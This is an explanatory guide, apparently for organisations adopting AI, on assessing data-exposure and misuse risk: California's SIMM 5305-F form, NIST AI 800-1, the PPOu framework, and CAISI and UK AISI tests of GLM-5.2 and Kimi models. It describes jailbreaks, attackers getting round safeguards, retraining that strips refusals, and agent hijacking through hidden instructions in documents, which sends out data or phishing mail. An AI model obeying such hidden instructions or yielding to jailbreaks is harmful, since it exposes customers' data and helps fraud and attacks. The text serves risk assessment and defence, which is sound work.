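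California's state government builds FIPS 199 into a form for generative AI. State bodies must complete the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), also known as SIMM 5305-F, when they buy, renew or build a generative AI system. The form also covers free tools if staff enter state data into them, and tools acquired before the form existed. Staff do not need to complete one to ask a public chatbot a general question without using state data.

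The chief information officer completes the first part, which begins with the supplier, product, model and version, licence tier and delivery method. The officer also describes the current business process and what the AI will change.

A checklist then sorts the data into three types.

| Data type | Examples from the checklist |
|---|---|
| Personal information | Names, home addresses, bank details, medical history, fingerprints, genetic data |
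| Confidential | Legal advice, encryption keys, trade secrets, tax records, criminal justice information |
| Public information | Traffic and census totals, research data that does not concern people |

"Sensitive data that requires a higher-than-normal assurance of accuracy and completeness" appears under both confidential and public information. As in the price list example, public data can still cause harm if it is wrong.

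The information security officer completes the FIPS 199 ratings, considering prompts, outputs, data sources and training data. The department then combines the FIPS 199 rating with the data type and the use.

| Level | Data and uses that lead to it |
|---|---|
| Low | No personal or confidential data, and either no part in decisions or an expert who checks the output against the original source |
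| Moderate | No personal or confidential data, but decisions about public services, decisions without an expert check, or mission-critical and public-facing systems |
| High | Personal or confidential data, or decisions that affect public safety |

As in the previous section, the overall level is the highest of the individual levels. In the department's example, a system that has a low FIPS 199 rating, supports the body's mission (moderate) and processes confidential data (high) is rated high overall.

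A system with confidential data could have a low FIPS 199 rating, because the rating depends on an officer's judgement of how bad a leak would be. An officer might decide that leaking a few confidential files would do little damage. The data type can override this judgement, so an optimistic officer cannot keep the system out of the high level. The disadvantage is that ordinary information can also put a system in the high level. Names and telephone numbers count as personal information, so a tool that tidies up a staff phone list could be at the same level as one that reads medical records.

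The officer also records how fully the body has identified its safeguards, on a scale from "not identified" to "fully identified". In California this answer does not change the risk level, whereas in Canada's questionnaire good safeguards can reduce the score. California's approach prevents a body from using promised safeguards to avoid scrutiny, but the rating doesn't show how much risk remains after safeguards are applied.

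Systems at the moderate or high level require a second part, with a list of 20 mandatory minimum safeguards. Those that protect data require the state body to:

- keep data in the United States when it uses a cloud system, and allow no remote access from abroad
- encrypt confidential, sensitive and personal information
- manage user accounts through the state's own identity system
- opt out of data collection and training for commercial models
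- ensure that nobody sells the data to data brokers
- stop contractors from using prompts and generated data for anything beyond the contract, unless the state agrees in writing

Other safeguards require that people verify outputs and that services continue if the AI fails. A few address misuse directly by prohibiting fraud, impersonation, phishing and large-scale tracking of individuals. The form is more explicit about misuse than most of the schemes in the previous section, although these safeguards come after the rating and do not affect it.

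The body ticks "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for each safeguard and discusses the answers with the department. Some answers are easy to verify, such as whether staff log in through the state's system. Others are promises about future behaviour, such as that the output will not infringe copyright. The Grok Build tests show that even a simple answer can mislead, because a body could truthfully have reported switching off the training setting while the tool continued to upload its code. None of the 20 safeguards directly limits how long a supplier may keep prompts, although the department suggests elsewhere in the form choosing suppliers with non-retention policies.

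The information security officer and the chief information officer sign the first part of the form to certify the use and the risk level. The chief information officer also confirms that the body's labour relations officer has reviewed the form, a requirement the department added in August 2025. Moderate-risk and high-risk systems also need signatures from the information officer and the information security officer of the agency above the body. If the body later switches on additional AI features, it must submit a new form.

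The department receives every form and may audit low ratings it doubts. Completed forms are confidential, whereas Canadian departments must publish their results. Confidentiality keeps details of the state's defences from attackers, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether bodies rate similar systems consistently.

### When the model itself becomes sensitive

A model can memorise parts of its training data, and someone who prompts it may be able to retrieve them. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) calculated how likely a model was to continue a passage from a book word for word. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce short excerpts at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure was 0.13%.

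The difference probably reflects how often each text appears online, since models tend to memorise what they see repeatedly. A record that appears once among trillions of words is therefore less likely to be memorised. Fine-tuning is a greater concern because the dataset is small and the training may go through it several times. The study concerns published books, so its percentages do not predict how much of an insurer's claim files a fine-tuned model would reveal. It also counts only exact wording, but a model that paraphrased a customer's diagnosis would do just as much harm.

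Fine-tuning also removes an access control. When the assistant retrieves a record from a database, software can first check whether the user may see it. A tuned model has no separate record to check, because training has spread the information across its parameters. FS-ISAC therefore advises firms not to tune a model on sensitive data if its users are not allowed to see that data. If the insurer tuned its assistant on health claims and then gave it to the motor claims team, a handler might obtain a diagnosis without opening a file.

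Tuning a model on customer data also makes that data harder to delete. A customer may have a legal right to have their data erased, and FS-ISAC tells firms to keep track of where they have used each customer's data. The insurer can delete a row from a database, but it may have to retrain a tuned model to remove what the model learned from that row.

A model tuned on confidential records should have at least the same FIPS 199 rating as those records, with similar limits on who can use, copy or download it. The same applies to backups and old versions. An adopter can reduce the danger by removing names and other identifying details before training, or by using artificial records that resemble real ones. Differential privacy adds carefully measured noise to make it hard to extract facts about any one person. These methods can make the model less useful. FS-ISAC suggests artificial data for early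 experiments but recommends that developers consider real data for the final model, the version most people will use.

### How the choice of hosting affects exposure

An adopter can also change who receives its data by choosing where the model runs. In the comparison below, a private cloud is a separate environment that the adopter rents from a cloud company.

| Hosting | Who outside the adopter may hold its data | Use for training | What remains exposed |
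|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | The app's operator, and any later owner | Some operators train on consumers' chats unless the user opts out | Whatever staff paste in, especially through personal accounts |
| Enterprise API | The provider, for the period in its terms | Usually only with the customer's permission | Stored prompts, and data that the adopter's software sends to other services |
| Private cloud | The cloud company, and sometimes the developer | Usually only with the customer's permission | The same, plus the adopter's mistakes in setting up the cloud |
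| Self-hosting | Nobody, if the adopter blocks outside connections | Only if the adopter does it | The adopter's own logs, backups, administrators and tuned models |

The California Department of Technology advises state bodies to avoid public tools for sensitive uses and choose in-house or private cloud systems instead. It adds that even a self-hosted tool could still expose data to the internet if it runs on a commercial cloud. The model's developer may also have rules that apply when a customer uses the model through a cloud company. Anthropic, for example, applies its retention rules to the models it lists even when a customer uses them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The adopter therefore has to check both the terms for the particular model and the cloud provider's terms.

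Even self-hosting keeps only the model in-house. The coding tools in the two reports ran on users' own computers and uploaded files from there. An insurer that hosts a model in its own building could still leak data through an assistant program, browser extension or monitoring service that contacts another company.

Before paying for a more private system, an adopter can check whether the model needs all the data. The California Department of Technology suggests disguising or removing sensitive details before they reach the model. The claims assistant does not need a customer's bank details to summarise a doctor's letter. If the insurer's software removes them first, no host can store them.

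## How is misuse potential estimated?

Once an adopter knows which records a system can reach, it can consider how someone might misuse those records and the model's other abilities. Misuse in general is too broad to estimate, so assessors describe particular misuses, look for evidence that each could succeed, and compare what someone could do with the system to what the same person could do without it.

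### Building a misuse scenario

A misuse scenario describes the actor and their goal, what the model would contribute, the access the system gives, the safeguards they would have to get past and the harm that would follow. For example, "A motor claims handler asks the assistant for an ex-partner's medical history" is specific enough to test, while "A member of staff abuses the assistant" leaves most of these details open.

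The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), call such a description a "threat profile". They advise developers to write down the chain of tasks that leads to the harm and work out where the model would help. One ability may need several profiles because, for example, a criminal gang and a government would make different use of a tool that finds software weaknesses.

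The chain matters because a model may help with a step that was already likely to succeed. Suppose a fraudster who invents a car accident has to produce convincing documents (90% likely to work), get past the insurer's fraud check (10%) and collect the money without being traced (90%). If the steps are independent, the whole scheme succeeds 8.1% of the time. A model that makes the documents certain to work raises this only to 9%, while one that doubles the chance of passing the fraud check raises it to 16.2%.

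The same model can also have very different misuse potential in different systems. In the table below, the insurer uses one model both to help staff draft letters and to run a public agent that settles claims.

| Part of the scenario | Internal drafting aid | Public claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | An employee, or a thief with an employee's login | Anyone who can open the website |
| Goal | Write letters that trick customers into revealing their bank details | Get paid for an accident that never happened |
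| What the model contributes | Fluent text, which free chatbots also produce | Decisions about claims, which a persistent fraudster may be able to sway |
| Access | Only the text the employee types in | Policy records and the payment system |
| Safeguards in the way | Trained refusals, named logins, logs and the threat of dismissal | Trained refusals, fraud checks, payment limits and human review of unusual claims |
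| Harm | Little more than the employee could do without the tool | A loss on every successful claim, and the same trick may work repeatedly |

The agent is more dangerous because the insurer lets strangers use it and has given it the power to pay them. Titus and Langevin (2024) called these opportunities to affect the world "available affordances" in *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group. They recommended that organisations assess affordances alongside a model's abilities. If the agent only prepares payments and a person approves them, it has fewer affordances, and a fraudster has to deceive both the agent and the person.

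A scenario should include only the safeguards that apply to the way the adopter accesses the model. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, describes five current practices: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, further training after the initial training, monitoring, access control and tests before release. An insurer that downloads a model's parameters, for example, still benefits from the filtered training data, but not from the provider's monitoring.

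### The PPOu framework

Once an organisation has described a misuse scenario, it needs to estimate how likely that scenario is. *The PPOu Framework* (2024), by Goldstein of Georgetown University and Sastry of OpenAI, divides the evidence into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use.

| Stage | Question | Main methods | Example for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the system do it at all? | Attempts by human testers or other AI models | A tester tries to get one false claim paid |
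| Performance | How well does it do it? | Standard test questions, experiments, comparison with other tools | The insurer submits many false claims to the agent and to its human staff |
| Observed use | Are people doing it? | Monitoring, investigations, databases of incidents | Fraud investigators look for the trick in paid claims |

Assessors first have to identify possible misuses. Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking experts in different fields, studying past incidents, reviewing published lists of risks and looking for weak points in important systems. Their framework can reduce uncertainty only about the misuses that assessors have identified.

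#### Plausibility

To test whether a misuse is plausible, an assessor identifies the skills it requires, defines success and then attempts it. The usual method is red-teaming, in which people act as attackers. For example, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes how investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, used common techniques to get around the safeguards of four popular AI platforms and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. The test showed that such misuse was possible, but not how much more the platforms would help an attacker than a search engine would.

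A successful test shows that a model could plausibly perform a dangerous task, but a failed test does not rule this out, because the testers may not have found the right way to bring out the ability. Goldstein and Sastry call this the "capability elicitation problem". They cite a study in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's results. Extra tools, repeated attempts or further training can have larger effects. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, so that a model that comes close to performing a dangerous task counts as plausibly able to do it.

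The results also depend on who does the testing. A developer's own staff know the model best, but they may feel pressure to play down problems before a release. Outside contractors bring other expertise, but confidentiality agreements may stop them from speaking publicly. Goldstein and Sastry also consider having an independent body oversee the testing. AI models can generate large numbers of test attacks cheaply, but testers would still be unsure what a failure means.

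#### Performance

At the performance stage, assessors measure how reliable, cheap and easy the misuse is, because a method that works once in a thousand attempts is of little use to most criminals. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are the cheapest method. Their results can be misleading if the answers were in the model's training data, or if the model uses a pattern in the test to guess the answer, such as the correct option usually being the longest. A model that passes a biology exam may also be of little practical help in a laboratory.

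Experiments come closer to real use. In one that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent 7,132 US state legislators letters, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the AI-written letters only slightly less often, which suggests that someone could use a model to fake public opinion. But researchers can't run such an experiment for every misuse. For example, it would be unethical to give a propaganda agency a new model to see how the agency uses it.

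The most important part of estimating misuse potential is comparing the model with other tools. In 2023, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four possible pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The result attracted attention from policymakers and the press, but the exercise did not test whether the students could have found as much with Google. According to Goldstein and Sastry, later studies that made this comparison had less clear results.

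#### Observed use

Observed use is the most direct evidence of misuse potential. Investigators record who uses the system, for what purpose and how often. Their findings can differ greatly from what analysts feared. Goldstein and Sastry recall that US government analysts in the 1980s worried that publishing the source code for encryption would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities.

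Many misusers avoid detection, and those who get caught may be less skilled than the rest. A count of known incidents therefore underestimates misuse and may misrepresent it. A new system has no record of incidents, and an old model's clean record is weak evidence that a more capable one won't be misused.

An adopter seldom has the resources for all three stages. It can usually test plausibility on its own system and keep the logs needed to detect misuse later. For performance, it often has to rely on the developer or outside testers, whose results may cover only the model and not the adopter's whole system. Goldstein and Sastry wrote mainly about people who use a system themselves, not about systems that act automatically. Agent hijacking needs a separate scenario because the attacker may never log in. The adopter should test the system with hostile emails and documents as well as hostile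 questions.

### NIST's draft guidelines

AI 800-1 has seven objectives and places this kind of evidence within a longer process. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote it mainly for developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could also do serious harm. The document covers deliberate misuse that threatens public safety or national security, such as getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. It also covers the creation of sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent.

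1. Identify potential misuse, by studying similar models already in use and writing threat profiles before training begins.
2. Plan how to manage it, by matching each expected ability to suitable safeguards.
3. Protect the model from theft and other unauthorised access, where necessary.
4. Measure the risk, by testing the model's abilities and having a red team attack its safeguards.
5. Reduce the risk before deployment, and delay or limit the deployment if the safeguards are inadequate.
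6. Monitor for misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the organisation manages misuse, and report incidents.

Some of the institute's advice on testing would also help adopters. It recommends giving the red team at least as much information as a real attacker would have. If the testers have less time or expertise than an attacker, the organisation can make their task easier to compensate. It can also leave a margin of safety between the risk it estimates and the risk it expects in real use, because people may find new ways to misuse a model after its release.

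#### Marginal risk

NIST's misuse guidelines concern marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could do without it. Assessors first consider what other tools an attacker has, including existing models, and then estimate what the new model changes. NIST said in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, its announcement of the second draft, that it had clarified the importance of this approach after more than 70 experts commented on the first draft.

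Measuring marginal risk, the misuse risk a model adds to a baseline, prevents an organisation from blaming the model for harm that would have happened anyway. But the result depends on the baseline. If developers compare each new model with the best one already available, every release can appear to add little risk while the total grows. Titus and Langevin asked NIST to address absolute risk, the total misuse risk in a given context, as well as marginal risk.

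An insurer's assessors should compare an AI claims agent with the insurer's previous way of handling claims, as well as with the tools that fraudsters already have. If a fraudster moves from a rival insurer to this one because its agent is easier to fool, the total amount of fraud in the country may not increase, but this insurer still loses money.

#### What the guidelines ask of other organisations

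The guidelines call adopters "deployers" and list them alongside companies that adapt models or build applications on them. The institute recommends that deployers start from the information the developer shares and then address the misuse risks of their own deployment, focusing particularly on objectives 5 and 6. The insurer would decide which safeguards its claims agent needs before launch, then watch for misuse. Platforms that host models or sell applications can prohibit misuse in their terms of service and monitor for violations. Outside evaluators can check developers' work, and users can report abuse.

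All this depends on developers sharing useful information. The institute says their public reports should include the steps that deployers need to take. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) welcomed the advice for organisations other than developers, but warned in its comments on the second draft that vague documents often don't help their intended readers. It recommended that developers consult those readers when preparing the documents. CDT also wanted clearer advice on privacy, because users may type highly sensitive information into a model. It favoured monitoring methods that show the developer only anonymous, combined data.

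#### Status and related documents

AI 800-1 is voluntary and still appears to be a draft in early December 2026. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) web page, last updated in January 2025, lists it as a second public draft. Comments on that version closed on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's online tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, gives its status since then as "processing consultation". On 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft came out, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the guidelines. The institute's name has also changed, and NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) calls NIST's centre for AI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

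NIST has continued to work on measurement. In January, NIST (2026) asked for comments on a draft about automated benchmarks, including comments from procurement specialists who use benchmark results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, invites comments until 22 February on a draft about "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone with a task. An adopter can therefore take methods from AI 800-1, but should not present it as a finished federal standard.

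Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) reported that NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, is in final form. The profile covers risks ranging from invented facts to easier cyberattacks, and treats deliberate abuse by people as one source of risk among several. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect people and society. Organisations that follow it consider unintended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. In international safety standards, "foreseeable misuse" usually means any predictable use that the supplier did not intend, so it includes careless use as well as malicious use. Both documents can help an adopter think of scenarios, but the adopter will need other methods to estimate how likely those scenarios are.

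### Putting a number on added harm

Where an adopter has enough information, it can express marginal risk as an amount of harm per year:

**Added harm = attempts × (success rate with the system − success rate without it) × harm per success**

Suppose the insurer expects 200 large false claims a year. The claims agent would pay 5% of them, whereas the insurer's human staff pay 2%. Each successful fraud costs $40,000.

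1. The difference in success rates is 5% − 2%, or 3 percentage points.
2. Across 200 attempts, that means 6 more successful frauds a year.
3. At $40,000 each, the added harm is $240,000 a year.

The total loss with the agent would be $400,000, but $160,000 of that would have occurred anyway.

The insurer may know the number of attempts and the average loss fairly well from its own records. The difference in success rates is much harder to establish because the agent is new. If that difference could be anywhere from 0.5 to 8 percentage points, the resulting estimate has a very wide range.

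| Difference in success rates | Extra successful frauds a year | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 1 | $40,000 |
| 3 percentage points | 6 | $240,000 |
| 8 percentage points | 16 | $640,000 |

A small test would not narrow the range much. Suppose the insurer sends 100 false claims to the agent and 100 to its staff, and the agent pays 5 while the staff pay 2. The usual 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 8 percentage points, so the agent might be harder to fool than the staff. With 1,000 claims in each group and the same percentages, the interval shrinks to about 1.4 to 4.6 points, or roughly $110,000 to $370,000 a year. The result still holds only if the testers are about as skilled as real fraudsters.

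The uncertainty can change the decision. Suppose an extra identity check costs $50,000 a year. If the added harm is $240,000, the check has to prevent about a fifth of it to pay for itself. If the added harm is only $40,000, the check costs more than it could save on these claims.

The formula also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. A system that answers instantly, at any hour, may attract far more. If the agent drew 1,000 attempts a year instead of 200, with the same 5% success rate, fraud would cost $2 million. Subtracting the $160,000 that would have occurred anyway leaves $1.84 million in added harm, nearly eight times the original estimate. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises assessors to consider whether a model makes malicious activity cheaper, more frequent or larger in scale. If it does any of these, the insurer should calculate the total harm with the system and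 subtract the total harm without it.

### Risk estimates or capability thresholds

Because these estimates are so uncertain, experts disagree about how much should depend on them. The first draft of AI 800-1, from July 2024, recommended that before deploying a model, developers estimate its misuse risk and compare it with the most risk they were willing to accept. In their comments on that draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at GovAI objected that risk estimates were too unreliable to determine deployment decisions.

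Limits on misuse potential can be set as risk thresholds or capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, for example "no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a mass-casualty attack". A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs particular safeguards, for example "if the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, release it only with safeguards that withstand expert attack". Testers can check a model's abilities more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of an attack.

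Schuett and colleagues wanted to keep using risk estimates because capability thresholds need some justification, and the amount of harm that society will accept is a more principled basis than a test score. They proposed that developers use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, and then base decisions about particular models on the capability thresholds. Risk estimates could still inform those decisions. Several developers already used capability thresholds in 2024, and a later section describes the ones they use now.

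Requiring strong safeguards once a model has a dangerous ability works best when the harm is rare and extreme. If an attack would cause $1 billion of damage, and a model raises its annual probability by between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected added harm is between $100,000 and $10 million a year. Few records exist that could narrow this range, but under such a rule organisations don't have to choose a figure.

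Capability tests also have weaknesses, however. Schuett and colleagues noted that a model may do well on a weapons benchmark because it has memorised the answers, and that people may fail to benefit from an ability the model does have. A capability threshold also omits much of what determines misuse in a particular organisation. For example, the drafting aid and the claims agent use the same model, so testing the model alone would give both the same result.

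In the second draft, the institute moved partly towards GovAI's position. It now advises developers to match each expected ability to suitable safeguards, but still wants them to show that the remaining risk is within their tolerance before they deploy. It also lists several reasons why measurements of misuse risk may be wrong, including the difficulty of imitating real attackers.

CDT did not take a side in its comments on the second draft, but its recommendations would improve the evidence for either approach. It urged developers to consult independent experts, who have less interest in a favourable result than employees do, and to include social scientists, who can study who is likely to misuse a model and how they usually behave. Tests of the model's abilities do not measure this. In the insurer's case, a fraud investigator may know more about the number of attempts than the engineers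 who built the agent.

An adopter can use both approaches for different scenarios. Insurance fraud is common and each case costs a limited amount, so the insurer can estimate the harm, run the agent on a small scale and correct the estimate as claims come in. The laboratory whose model answers chemistry questions can't learn from experience, because even one poisoning would be unacceptable. It should set a rule before testing begins, such as that if the model gives useful help with making a poison, people may use it only through named, monitored accounts.

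## What do tests of a model show about misuse?

Most adopters depend on published tests from developers, government institutes and independent researchers to find out how well a model can hack or help with a weapon. These tests measure different things, so a supplier who reports only that a model "passed its safety tests" tells the adopter very little.

### Four measurements

| Measurement | What testers do | An insurer's scenario that depends on it |
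|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability | Give the model harmful tasks and score its work | A dishonest programmer uses the model to break into the policy database |
| Refusal | Make harmful requests in plain words | A customer asks the chatbot for a forged repair invoice |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Make the same requests with a prompt written to get around refusals | The customer rewords the request until the chatbot complies |
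| Resistance to agent hijacking | Hide instructions in the material an agent reads | A PDF in a claim tells the assistant to send out other customers' details |

A good result on one measurement does not imply a good result on another. A weak model may comply with every harmful request and still be of little use to a criminal, while a strong model that refuses plain requests may comply when someone uses a jailbreak. A model that refuses harmful requests may also still be hijacked, because a hidden instruction need not look harmful. For example, a model that has learned to refuse requests for malware may still follow a hidden instruction to "forward this file to the address below", since that is an ordinary office task.

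### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

All four measurements come from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST formerly called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Z.ai had published no test results on hacking ability, safeguards or hijacking.

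To measure dangerous ability, CAISI used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) it can. The score is the percentage of milestones the model reaches, from reproducing a crash to running any code an attacker chooses. CAISI also used CTF-Archive, a set of difficult hacking puzzles.

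| Model | Developer | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 ranked last on both tests, but GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview ranked in a different order on each. Even "hacking ability" is therefore too broad for one test to measure.

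CAISI combines such results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). On CAISI's published scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of success on a task to about 91%. GLM-5.2 scored close to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The ability was therefore not new, which matters for marginal risk, but people could now have it without a provider monitoring their use.

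The refusal tests gave conflicting results. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, such as developing malicious code or evading defences, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then gave it 10 ExploitBench tasks, each lasting up to 300 messages, and it never refused any part of them. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks when nobody states a malicious purpose. Security staff also build exploits for legitimate reasons, so a developer cannot simply train a model to refuse all such work. A high refusal rate on short, openly malicious requests is weak evidence of how a model will behave as an agent on long technical jobs.

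In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the US models CAISI tested, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The result shows that GLM-5.2's safeguards in this area are weaker than the US models', but it does not show that its answers would help someone make a weapon.

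CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and used whichever worked best against each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the malicious cyber requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed in both biology and hacking. Testers score detail separately from compliance because a model that complies without giving useful detail hasn't helped a criminal much.

CAISI tested hijacking in a simulated office, where an agent worked with invented emails, calendar events and documents. None of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that searched for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the US models. This harder test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack. The insurer could reasonably prefer GLM-5.2 to other open-weight models for an assistant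 that reads email, but it should not conclude from the public attacks that the model is immune to hijacking.

### Which safeguards were active

The comparison between GLM-5.2 and the US models depends on which safeguards CAISI left on. Model-level safeguards, such as trained refusals, are part of the model, while system-level safeguards, such as filters that block certain topics, are separate software that a provider runs alongside it.

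| Test | US models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability | Model-level on, system-level off | Model-level on, no system-level safeguards |
| Refusal, jailbreaks and hijacking | Both on, as in the public versions | Model-level on, no system-level safeguards |

CAISI switched off the US models' filters for the ability tests to find out the most those models could do. The public uses versions with the filters on, so people may get much less help from Mythos Preview than its ExploitBench score suggests. Anyone can run GLM-5.2 as CAISI did, so this caveat does not apply to its score.

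In the other tests, CAISI compared US models that had filters with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that had none. This is a fair comparison for an adopter choosing between using a US provider's API and running its own copy of GLM-5.2, but it doesn't show which developer trained its model better. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and did not test Z.ai's API or any other host's. A host that adds good filters might get better results.

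For self-hosted models, CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse. It measured how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts, without retraining it. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) found that such retraining could disable an open-weight model's refusals without harming its abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that developers cannot withdraw copies of an open-weight model after releasing it.

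How much this matters to an adopter depends on the person in the scenario. If the insurer hosts GLM-5.2 itself, a customer who uses the website's chatbot cannot alter the weights, so the refusal and jailbreak results still apply. An engineer who manages the server can alter them, so the insurer should assume that the model will help that engineer with anything it can do. An outsider who wants to hijack the assistant can't alter the insurer's copy, but can download an identical one and practise attacks on it in private.

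### Earlier and later models

GLM-5.2 did much better than Chinese models had a year earlier. In September 2025, CAISI evaluated three models from DeepSeek and four from US developers. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on leading US models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

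The two evaluations covered different models and used partly different tests, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But the results are far enough apart that an adopter should look up the particular model instead of judging it by its country or by whether its weights are open. The White House's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented the DeepSeek results as evidence that "American AI dominates", so an adopter should also look for a second tester where possible. UK AISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 on its own set of 70 hacking tasks and also found the model comparable to Opus 4.6.

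The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in July. They used ExploitBench and a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on the network takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The ExploitBench scores below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which gives them to one decimal place.

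| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws for which the model gained full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in the simulated network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the simulated attack. Although it reached only step 17 on average, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. An attacker needs to succeed only once, so the best attempt can matter more than the average. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the network had no active defenders and Kimi K3 was not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

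GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench here but 21.4% in CAISI's own report a few weeks earlier. CAISI gave its figure a margin of only 0.9 points either way, so the gap is probably due to differences in how the institutes ran the test. A gap of a few points between separate reports is therefore not a good reason for an adopter to choose one model over another.

These findings also go out of date quickly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but delayed releasing its weights for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench. That is more than twice the score of GLM-5.2, after only two months. An adopter that approved "Z.ai's open model" in July without naming the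 version would have approved a much stronger hacking tool by September.

### Removing cyberattack material from training

Filtering a model's training data is a safeguard that remains after someone downloads the model. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights in November 2026, and measured the effect.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at exploiting flaws as training continued. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of training. It removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks. It then tested versions trained with and without the removed content on exploiting recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel. The scores below are from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and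 says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, so most of the improvement remained. One likely reason is that writing an exploit draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot counted a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts, so the model's success rate on a single attempt may be lower.

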